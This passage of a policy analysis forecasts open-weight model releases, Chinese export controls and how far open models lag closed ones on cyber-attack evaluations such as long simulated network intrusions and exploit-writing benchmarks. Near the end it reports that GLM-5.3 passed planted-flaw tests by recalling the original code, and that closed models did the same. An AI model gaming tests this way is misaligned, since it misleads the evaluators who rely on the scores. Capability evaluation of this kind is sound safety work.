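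The first term, α₀, is the cost of preparing an open release. δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, which it gives up by opening the model. ε is its gain in reputation, and c is what it saves by leaving users to run the model themselves. The developer opens the model only if p is higher than the right-hand side.

If the model's quality doubles both before and after fine-tuning, the regulator has to impose twice the cost. A fixed exemption may therefore persuade the developer of a weak model but not the developer of a strong one.

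Qiu and colleagues find that the rule can leave both firms better off when the model is weak, because the developer opens it and the specialist improves it a great deal. When the model is stronger, the rule can benefit the specialist but hurt the developer. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, which leaves both firms worse off. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer may not release the model at all.

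The weakest assumption is that there is no competing developer, since several of the main reasons to publish involve competitors. A single scale for openness is also a crude substitute for a legal definition. None of the open releases that Mozilla examined met the Open Source Initiative's standard on data. A law that adopted that standard would therefore give their developers no advantage for publishing weights alone, and its effect would depend on whether they were willing to disclose their data too.

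### Meta and OpenAI

Meta looks like the ideal publisher in Habibi's theory, because it earns money from advertising and has many products that could use a better model. It published its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only in its own apps and through an API. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change to the poor reception of Llama 4, after which Meta formed an expensive new team.

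The threshold argument doesn't explain this well. A company with a disappointing model has little lead to protect, so Meta should have become more willing to publish. Meta may have been thinking about its next model instead, which would cost more and might be good enough to sell.

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a small number of companies should not control superintelligence. But Moonshot had published K3 two weeks earlier, so a closed Muse Spark had to compete with a much better free model. This fits the last row of the illustration, although the timing could be a coincidence.

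Glimmer's release is weak evidence about Meta's policy, because the model is much smaller than the leading ones and Meta probably loses few sales by releasing it. Whether Meta keeps its promise about Muse Spark 1.2 will be better evidence. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, which would let them block a release.

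OpenAI's history fits the threshold better. It published GPT-1 and, in stages, GPT-2, then kept GPT-3 closed. Habibi notes that GPT-3 was far ahead of the open models of its time. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its flagships closed. A weaker open model can attract developers without replacing the product that earns the money, so the release of gpt-oss did not indicate that OpenAI would publish a flagship.

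### Z.ai and Alibaba

Z.ai turned to open weights after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The threshold argument is one explanation, since a strong free model reduces what customers will pay for a closed one. But Z.ai may also have wanted the attention that DeepSeek had won, or have responded to encouragement from Beijing. The order of events doesn't show which of these motives mattered. Z.ai was still publishing weights in August 2026, when it released GLM-5.3 after security reviews, even though it had more revenue than Moonshot. Growing sales therefore don't always lead a company to stop publishing its weights.

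Alibaba is the hardest company to predict. On 16 November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) quotes a promise, with no sizes, licence or date, that smaller open-weight models would follow "soon".

Qwen4-Max had no clear lead over its competitors, so a wish to protect API sales does not easily explain why Alibaba kept the weights closed, though some of its managers had worried about those sales in January. On Alibaba's own charts, the model scored 75.7 on one coding test, against 75.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 48.5 on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, against Kimi's 67.2 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba also set a low price of $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. In Xu and colleagues' theory, a company that cuts its price to keep customers also becomes more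 open, but Alibaba combined a low price with closed weights.

Alibaba's cloud business may explain why it would sell access to a model cheaply but keep the weights closed. The company makes its own AI chips and plans to build 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Customers have to use Alibaba's service to run a closed model, but they can run an open one elsewhere. Selling a complement such as cloud computing is usually a reason to publish weights, but it can become a reason to withhold them if publishing would let customers use a competitor's cloud.

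Alibaba may also have withheld the weights because the model was dangerous. It said it had removed training data that would improve the model's attack skills and kept data on defence. Removing that data would have made the weights safer to publish, so it doesn't by itself explain why Alibaba withheld them. Tencent and Moonshot also reduced the offensive abilities of their recent models. Thirdly, Alibaba may have been responding to the export controls that Beijing proposed in October, which could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models. The launch fits all three explanations, and more than one may be true.

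### Making the forecast

An analyst should first check whether the company released the weights of its last few flagship models, leaving out small ones, though so few releases give only a rough starting point. The analyst should then estimate the new model's lead over the best open model, using independent tests where possible, and ask how the company would earn money if it published the weights. Whenever a rival publishes a strong model, as Moonshot did before Meta's announcement, the analyst should revise the prediction.

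A company may show several signs before it turns to closed weights. It may sell its strongest version only through an API while it publishes smaller ones, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 Max. It may restrict commercial hosting in its licence, spend heavily on a new team, or appear to have an internal dispute over revenue. Its lobbying can also be a sign. In Habibi's theory, a company with a large lead gains when open models improve more slowly, so a company that starts to argue for limits on open models is unlikely to publish its own flagship soon.

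A launch without weights is a much weaker sign of a change in policy, because the company may publish them later. Alibaba had published neither weights nor benchmark results when it previewed Qwen3.8 in July (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*), but by August news reports were listing Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before it published the weights.

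The economic theories are most clearly wrong about the Chinese start-ups. Habibi expects small companies with few applications of their own to keep their models closed and earn their money from fees, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all published models near the frontier. They had stronger closed competitors, and they could use the attention they won to raise money from investors. The theories also treat each company as a single decision-maker, which Alibaba was not in January. They leave out the danger of a release and the government's power to stop one.

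Alibaba's next decisions should show why it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. If it publishes them soon after a rival releases a better open model, its motive was probably commercial. If it waits until Beijing settles the export rules, the law probably mattered more. If it publishes a large Qwen4 model only after further reducing the model's cyber abilities, its concern about danger was probably genuine.

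## Predicting what an authoritarian government will let out

The Chinese government can stop Alibaba from publishing Qwen4-Max even if the company decides that publishing would be profitable, so a forecast about a Chinese model has to cover both the government and the company. So far the government has been permissive. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that officials have legal and informal ways to stop any Chinese company from publishing, and concludes that they did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That seems right, though it doesn't show how closely officials examined those models before release.

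### What Beijing gains from open weights

China is short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that the country had 5% as much as the United States and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. This is an executive's claim, not a measurement, but the gap in spending is consistent with it. Open release makes the shortage easier to manage because outside developers improve the models at their own expense and foreign hosts serve customers on their own chips. Otherwise, a Chinese company with few chips would struggle to serve its users and train its next model at the same time.

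Publishing a model's weights also helps Chinese chipmakers. Customers find it hard to switch from Nvidia's chips because developers have written AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for many years. With the weights, a company such as Huawei can adapt its own chips and software to the model. Liang claims that Chinese products are quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage, although he says it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

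The Chinese government also wants influence abroad. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and the UN secretary-general attended, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. WAICO will be based there, and its stated aim is to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up to finance development, but say China now mainly offers models instead of loans. They quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects countries that use these models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

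Zhang may be too optimistic. Rakuten built its AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March, on DeepSeek V3, with some Japanese government funding. People learned of the DeepSeek base only by inspecting the model's configuration files. Using DeepSeek's weights did not oblige Japan to adopt any Chinese rule, and Beijing cannot take the copy back. Beijing has more influence over countries that want the next model. WAICO could add to that influence, because an organisation that distributes models can also ration them. China's commerce ministry has already promised easier technology exports between WAICO's members (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

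### Ministries and armed forces

A ministry, a state bank or an army can run a downloaded model on offline machines. It can then test and fine-tune the model on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. Cheung and Wang argue that this fits Beijing's idea of national security, which includes economic development and independence from foreign suppliers. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in China and let officials inspect the service, but its owner could still withdraw it.

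Armies can do the same with foreign models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, now long obsolete, for military intelligence work. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta could not enforce them against people who already had the weights. The American or Indian armed forces could now run K3 offline just as easily.

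Military use only partly explains why Beijing allows publication. The government could order Moonshot to give its weights to ministries, the armed forces and Chinese chipmakers without publishing them. Publication avoids negotiations and lets small firms and universities take part, but the state could get most of these domestic benefits without it. It could not get foreign influence or the help of foreign developers and hosts that way. These foreign benefits matter most to a forecast because officials would lose them by closing the models.

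### Reasons to stop publication

Webster thinks the possibility of dissidents using open models is unlikely to lead the Communist Party to restrict the models, though outsiders often expect it to. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users post, whether or not an AI model wrote the message.

The risk of cyberattacks is a more plausible reason for China to restrict releases. Webster cites an analysis by the US and British governments that rated recent Chinese models well below the best American ones at cyberattacks. It also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. If a Chinese company published a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, criminals could use it against Chinese systems, and the world might blame China for attacks elsewhere. Webster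 cautions that a model alone does not make an attacker dangerous, because the attacker also needs skill and computing power. China was already vulnerable to the US government, which has access to stronger models.

A demonstration that a model could help someone create a dangerous pathogen might also alarm officials. They could forbid publication, or instead require developers to remove the relevant training data or strengthen the model's refusals, though refusals do little to prevent misuse of an open model. Webster argues that Beijing might consider such measures sufficient, but takes no position on whether they are.

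Chinese officials may also believe that they can safely wait. Webster reports a consensus in Silicon Valley that the leading open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones, so new dangers should appear in America first. But waiting gives officials warning only if American companies disclose what they find, and it does nothing about Chinese models that are already public when the danger becomes clear.

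The government also wants to keep Chinese know-how at home. The HK01 commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026) says that Chinese solar companies helped create their own competitors by exporting technology and production lines. In AI, as ChinaTalk (2026) notes, companies that publish weights usually keep the training data and code private, so a government can allow the release of weights and still protect much of the knowledge needed to make the next model.

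Finally, control over exports gives Beijing something to bargain with. It has used its catalogue of controlled technologies this way before. In 2020 it added algorithms to the list after the Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, The Straits Times reports. HK01's commentary welcomes the prospect that China will now have its own "cards" to play against American limits on chips. But models give China less leverage than rare earths, whose export it also controls, because factories use up rare earths and have to buy more, while a downloaded model keeps working.

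### The three-tier proposal

Several Chinese legal scholars want to treat models differently according to their sensitivity. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University set out such a scheme at a meeting held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Cheung and Wang describe its three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file a notice with the regulator and publish.
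- Frontier and strategically important technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would open it only in a limited way under strict control.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the part about computer weaknesses would forbid almost every strong coding model, including several that Chinese companies have already published, so a government would need to set a threshold.

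These proposals came from scholars and were not government policy. But by late July Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the idea of tiers to the public, and in October the government proposed rules that partly resemble Chen's scheme.

### Announcement 48

Announcement 48, the draft export controls of 16 October 2026, would add 40 technologies to the technology export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted. A company may not export a prohibited technology and needs a licence to export a restricted one.

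The prohibited entries include models offered as a service and trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. They also include AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for use in those systems. The restricted entries in Akin's list include AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, designs for some AI and memory chips, technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and some translation systems for China's minority languages.

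Models trained on "important data", a broader class than core data, are also restricted. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. The first applies if anyone can legally obtain the data. The second applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the model does not reproduce them, the developer takes the necessary security measures, and the data do not substantially improve core research abilities in the field they come from.

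For open releases, the most important entry restricts the core technology of large models. This means the weights, but also key checkpoints, source code, the design of the model and methods for training it or running it faster. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, which are roughly the same as weights.
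- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

Some news reports, including one in The Straits Times, combine the data and size tests, so that a model would need a licence only if it had two trillion parameters and was also trained on important data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the tests as separate, so a large model would need a licence whatever its training data.

The ranking condition is vague. ChinaTalk reports that the top-ten ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else, and that the draft does not specify which organisation's ranking counts. Rankings often disagree, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

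The controls do not cover technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. This exclusion does not help a company that wants to publish a model for the first time. For that case the ministry proposes an automatic licence, which Xie and Huang say would let companies export almost as soon as they file. But the licence is available only for restricted technology, so nobody could use it to publish a prohibited model.

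Companies could sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without a licence, because the weights would stay where they are. The controls would also exempt small versions that run on a customer's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company that used its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence.

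The public could comment until 15 November. No final text had appeared by early December, when the law firm Yulchon wrote in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) that the final scope was still to come.

However, the duty to register exports of the 40 technologies is already in force. Under the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), a company must register when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. The company has to name the recipient, country, use and expected price. Exports that were under way on 16 October must also be registered.

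The rule on foreign control would cover cases like Manus, a start-up that made AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence in future.

The notice does not mention open release by name, and companies have to judge for themselves whether they must register. But the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects may refer to open release. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report by Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet of the state broadcaster, that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing deals abroad. Yuyuan Tantian has an interest in showing that the system works smoothly, but its report suggests that registration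 delayed these companies by no more than six days.

### Kimi K3 as an unpublished model

Suppose that Moonshot had just finished K3, had published nothing about it, and that the draft had taken effect unchanged.

Training a model takes roughly six operations for each weight in use and each token of training data. K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so Moonshot would have reached 10^26 FLOP only if it had trained K3 on about 160 trillion tokens:

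10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14.

Moonshot has not disclosed the real number. According to ChinaTalk, the research institute Epoch AI puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size would have trained K3 on about 32 trillion tokens and used a fifth of the threshold, so K3 probably does not meet this condition.

Later Chinese models might reach 10^26 operations. Sing Tao Headline's *國產AI下載量突破100億次 機械人銷量佔全球70%* (2026) reports the industry ministry's figure of 2,185 quintillion operations a second for China's total AI computing capacity in June. One per cent of that capacity, running at a third of its rated speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about five months. The main difficulty for a Chinese company is getting that many good chips in one place.

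K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it clearly meets the size condition. It would probably have met the ranking condition at launch too, since it beat every rival in a blind comparison of models on coding web pages. Either condition would be enough to restrict it. A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but a model good enough to attract attention would probably still reach the top ten in some ranking.

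The training data could make the outcome stricter. Outsiders do not know what Moonshot used. If K3 had learned from core data, and Moonshot offered it as a service, the model would be prohibited and Moonshot could not get an automatic licence. Officials might also ask whether K3's cyber abilities bring it under the entries on malicious code or finding vulnerabilities, which gives Chinese developers another reason to reduce those abilities before release. If K3 is only restricted, the result depends on what Moonshot does with it:

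| What Moonshot does with K3 | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs K3 abroad on its own cloud | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs unpublished K3 on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Lets a foreign host run K3 after publishing it | No licence for the published weights |

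Moonshot would therefore find it easier to give K3 to the whole world than to one foreign hospital. This makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse, but it makes more sense if the government mainly wants to stop companies from selling technology privately to foreign competitors while keeping the benefits of open release.

K3's weights have been public since July, so the draft would not restrict them. It would still require a licence for Moonshot's training code and checkpoints, which remain unpublished.

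### Closing the models or gaining the means to close them

The draft can be read as a sign that Beijing has begun to close its models. In July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials at the meetings also suggested treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence, according to Cheung and Wang. The thresholds would cover more models over time because companies keep building larger ones. Alibaba, for example, plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies that use DeepSeek or Qwen can no longer be sure of future releases.

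The other interpretation, held by Thorbecke, is that Beijing wants the ability to close its models but does not intend to use it yet. The automatic licence and the registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax support this. After the consultation, an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times (2026) again promised "immediate approval upon filing" and denied that China was building barriers. Its author works for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the article is evidence of what the state wants foreigners to hear, not independent support for Thorbecke's view.

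The draft fits Thorbecke's interpretation better. A government that wanted to end open releases would be unlikely to exempt everything already public and offer automatic licences for the rest. The July meetings also did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3 less than three weeks after Reuters reported on them.

But Webster notes that Beijing could already stop a release before October. The draft adds advance notice and a routine procedure, which would let officials delay or refuse one model without banning all of them. Chen's scheme would require a security assessment for frontier models, whereas the draft requires only an automatic licence. If officials later made the licence an ordinary one, the rules would come close to Chen's proposal.

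The Chinese government will therefore probably allow publication of a flagship model that is not much more dangerous than K3, at least in the first months of the new rules. This would become less likely if the final text of the rules drops the automatic licence for open release or adds a safety test to it.

Observers can easily mistake a company's decision to keep a model closed for a government decision. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, from Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, notes that Alibaba was keeping its best model closed by April, and that some observers wondered whether a change in policy was coming. DeepSeek and Moonshot then published their best models, so Alibaba's reason was probably commercial. Webster suggests watching for whether several companies that used to publish their best models stop doing so, or for signs that the government has required limits on an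 open model.

Speeches can also mislead. Xi's call in July to encourage open source repeated a phrase from a 2017 government plan, written before anyone had built a large language model. Some observers nonetheless seemed to think the call settled what the government would let out.

### The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia

Other authoritarian states also publish models, but these are much smaller than K3. Even the largest K2-Horizon model, from Abu Dhabi, would be far below Beijing's size threshold. In 2023, a state institute in the same city published Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of its time, but its next Falcon models were much smaller.

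In 2025 Saudi Arabia released a seven-billion-weight version of its Arabic model ALLaM for download. That November, Russia's state-controlled bank Sberbank released a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has about 700 billion weights, a quarter as many as K3. Size is only a rough guide to ability, and newer models may have changed how these countries rank.

The developers behind these releases are mostly state bodies or state-controlled companies, so there is less reason to forecast the company's decisions and the government's separately. They are also far behind the leader and, like any developer in that position, have little to lose by publishing.

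## Estimating how soon a capability can be downloaded

When a closed model first becomes able to attack a company's network by itself, a government will want to know how soon anyone can download a model that does the same. Researchers usually estimate this by measuring how long open-weight models have taken to match closed ones. Recent estimates of this lag mostly fall between three and eight months. The estimates differ because researchers test different skills and disagree about what counts as a match.

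### One model, several lags

An analyst first has to choose a capability, a test for it and a pass mark. These should be specific enough for anyone to check, such as completing a particular simulated attack at least once in ten attempts, rather than "good at hacking". The analyst then finds the first closed model and the first open-weight model that passed, and counts the months between their releases.

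For the open model, the right date is when the weights are published. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Using the announcement date would make the lag two weeks too short.

The choice of test matters much more. Z.ai published an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and several testers compared it with older closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covered cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), published on a personal website, used an index that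 the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| All cyber tests combined (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber, software, science and mathematics (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
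| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's 70 short tasks each test a separate skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. In the long attacks, a model has to plan dozens of steps and recover from its mistakes. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of one such attack and then got stuck. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few, but they are closer than the short tasks to what a real attacker does.

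CAISI combines its tests with item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. This lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91% of the time.

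### Epoch's four months

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

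An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of many recalculations of the index, each using a random resample of the benchmark results. This rule is generous because an open model can meet it when it is probably still worse. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months.

This also explains a puzzle in the numbers. The best score on the index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a lag of four months should correspond to a gap of

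15 × 4/12 = 5 points.

But Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, closed models gain 8 points in about 6.4 months, close to the six months under the stricter rule. The four-month figure is shorter mainly because it counts near misses as matches. Six months is the better estimate of how long an open model will take to match a closed model's score.

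### Whether the gap is closing

The lag Epoch measured grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. For cyber skills, AISI found that the lag shrank, from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for the latest models.

After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, CAISI reported that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. It put the model about eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5, while DeepSeek claimed rough parity with much newer models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI's finding may reflect a political agenda and notes that the gap on Artificial Analysis's index stayed roughly constant. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet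 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier.

Two months after V4 Pro, CAISI estimated from its own tests that GLM-5.2 was only six months behind. A single release can reverse the trend, so a few models are not enough to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek gave investors a much longer estimate of two years, which is far too long as a measure of the models themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, compared with 129.4 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship.

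Liang's estimate makes more sense as a claim about what Chinese companies could build before anyone else. A follower already knows that a skill is achievable and can study or copy the answers of the leader's model, so it may match that model within months even if building one like it unaided would have taken years. Liang also had a reason to stress the chip shortage to people who might pay for more chips.

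### Testing the forecast on a 32-step attack

"The Last Ones", one of AISI's long simulated attacks, can be used to check a forecast. The attacker starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 computers and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and the attacker is not penalized for setting off alarms, so this is easier than attacking a well-defended company.

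In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. In AISI's tests, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, the first open-weight success would come between August and November 2026.

It came slightly earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts in July, before Moonshot published the weights on the 27th. If the published model is the same as the one tested, people could download the capability three to four months after Mythos Preview first demonstrated it.

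Whether K3 matched Mythos Preview depends on what counts as a match, though. Both models finished in at least one attempt, but K3 was less reliable, completing 17 steps on average, five fewer than Mythos Preview had in April. By July the best American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished in six or seven of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are also too few for a precise comparison. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will manage at most one success in ten about 15% of the time, so K3's lower count could be due to chance. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. If K3 had failed all ten, the institutes would have recorded no match in July, and the forecast would still have looked sound.

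For misuse, a single success is the more important pass mark, because an attacker in this exercise can try again. At a success rate of 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Open models also make repetition cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro was too weak for extra attempts to help much.

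K3 was further behind at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

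### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon overtook K3 on cyber skills. By 16 October it was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

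Anthropic's tests suggest a shorter lag. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference is small enough to be chance. On this skill, an open model caught up with Mythos Preview between four and five months after April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the tests. The results cannot be compared directly with those of UK AISI and CAISI, which tested other models and may have used a different setup.

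The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The lag between GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is about eight months, though Irregular did not claim that the two were equally good.

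Outside cyber security, KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent ranking of models on difficult programming projects. GLM-5.3 was running inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and may not do as well in other setups. Newer open models, such as Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, may have changed the order since these tests.

### Where the estimates go wrong

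Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI thinks open developers do this more than closed ones, because open models tend to do worse on private tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. PortBench may be harder, which would also widen the gap between models. But GLM-5.2 also scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, so its lag there was more than four months.

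Easy tests can also hide a gap in capability. GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored above 94% on CAISI's three mathematics competitions, so those scores can't show much difference between them.

A model may also pass a test by recalling material that won't help it elsewhere. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory, according to Help Net Security. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but it can't do this with unpublished programs. The 80% figure overstates the problem, since in some of those runs the model had already found the flaw. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so the effect on the lag is unclear. Distillation raises a similar worry, because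 a model that copied another's answers may fail on tasks those answers did not cover.

Unreleased models also make the lag look too short. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public results, and closed laboratories do not always release their best ones. If a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open model matches it in July, the public lag is four months but the technical lag is six. The technical lag better measures how far behind open developers are, but an outsider who learned of the capability in March had only four months' notice.

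Testers can also make open models look worse than they are. Some hosts run compressed or badly configured copies. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers, using a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor its own settings had made the model much worse. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not try to get the most out of them.

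The average lag across many skills can be misleading for any one of them. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag was four months in May, but its *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found a shorter lag on cyber skills than overall. A government worried about one dangerous skill therefore needs a test of that skill.

Averages of past lags also omit every skill that no open model has matched yet. In July an analyst could have included the lag for the 32-step attack, which K3 had completed, but had no lag to record for the final stage of ExploitBench. The skills that take longest to match are added last, so the average is biased downwards.

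### Making an estimate

If a closed model first shows a new cyber skill in January 2027, AISI's range of four to seven months suggests that a downloadable model will match it between May and August. K3 finished the 32-step attack a little sooner than that range implied, so a cautious analyst would start the window in April. Irregular's results for GLM-5.3 are a reason to extend it to September.

A model that runs on a home computer will usually take longer to reach a given capability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models within a year.

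An unusually large advance could also break the pattern. In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If Anthropic's ExploitBench results are right, GLM-5.3 had repeated part of those jumps by the end of August.

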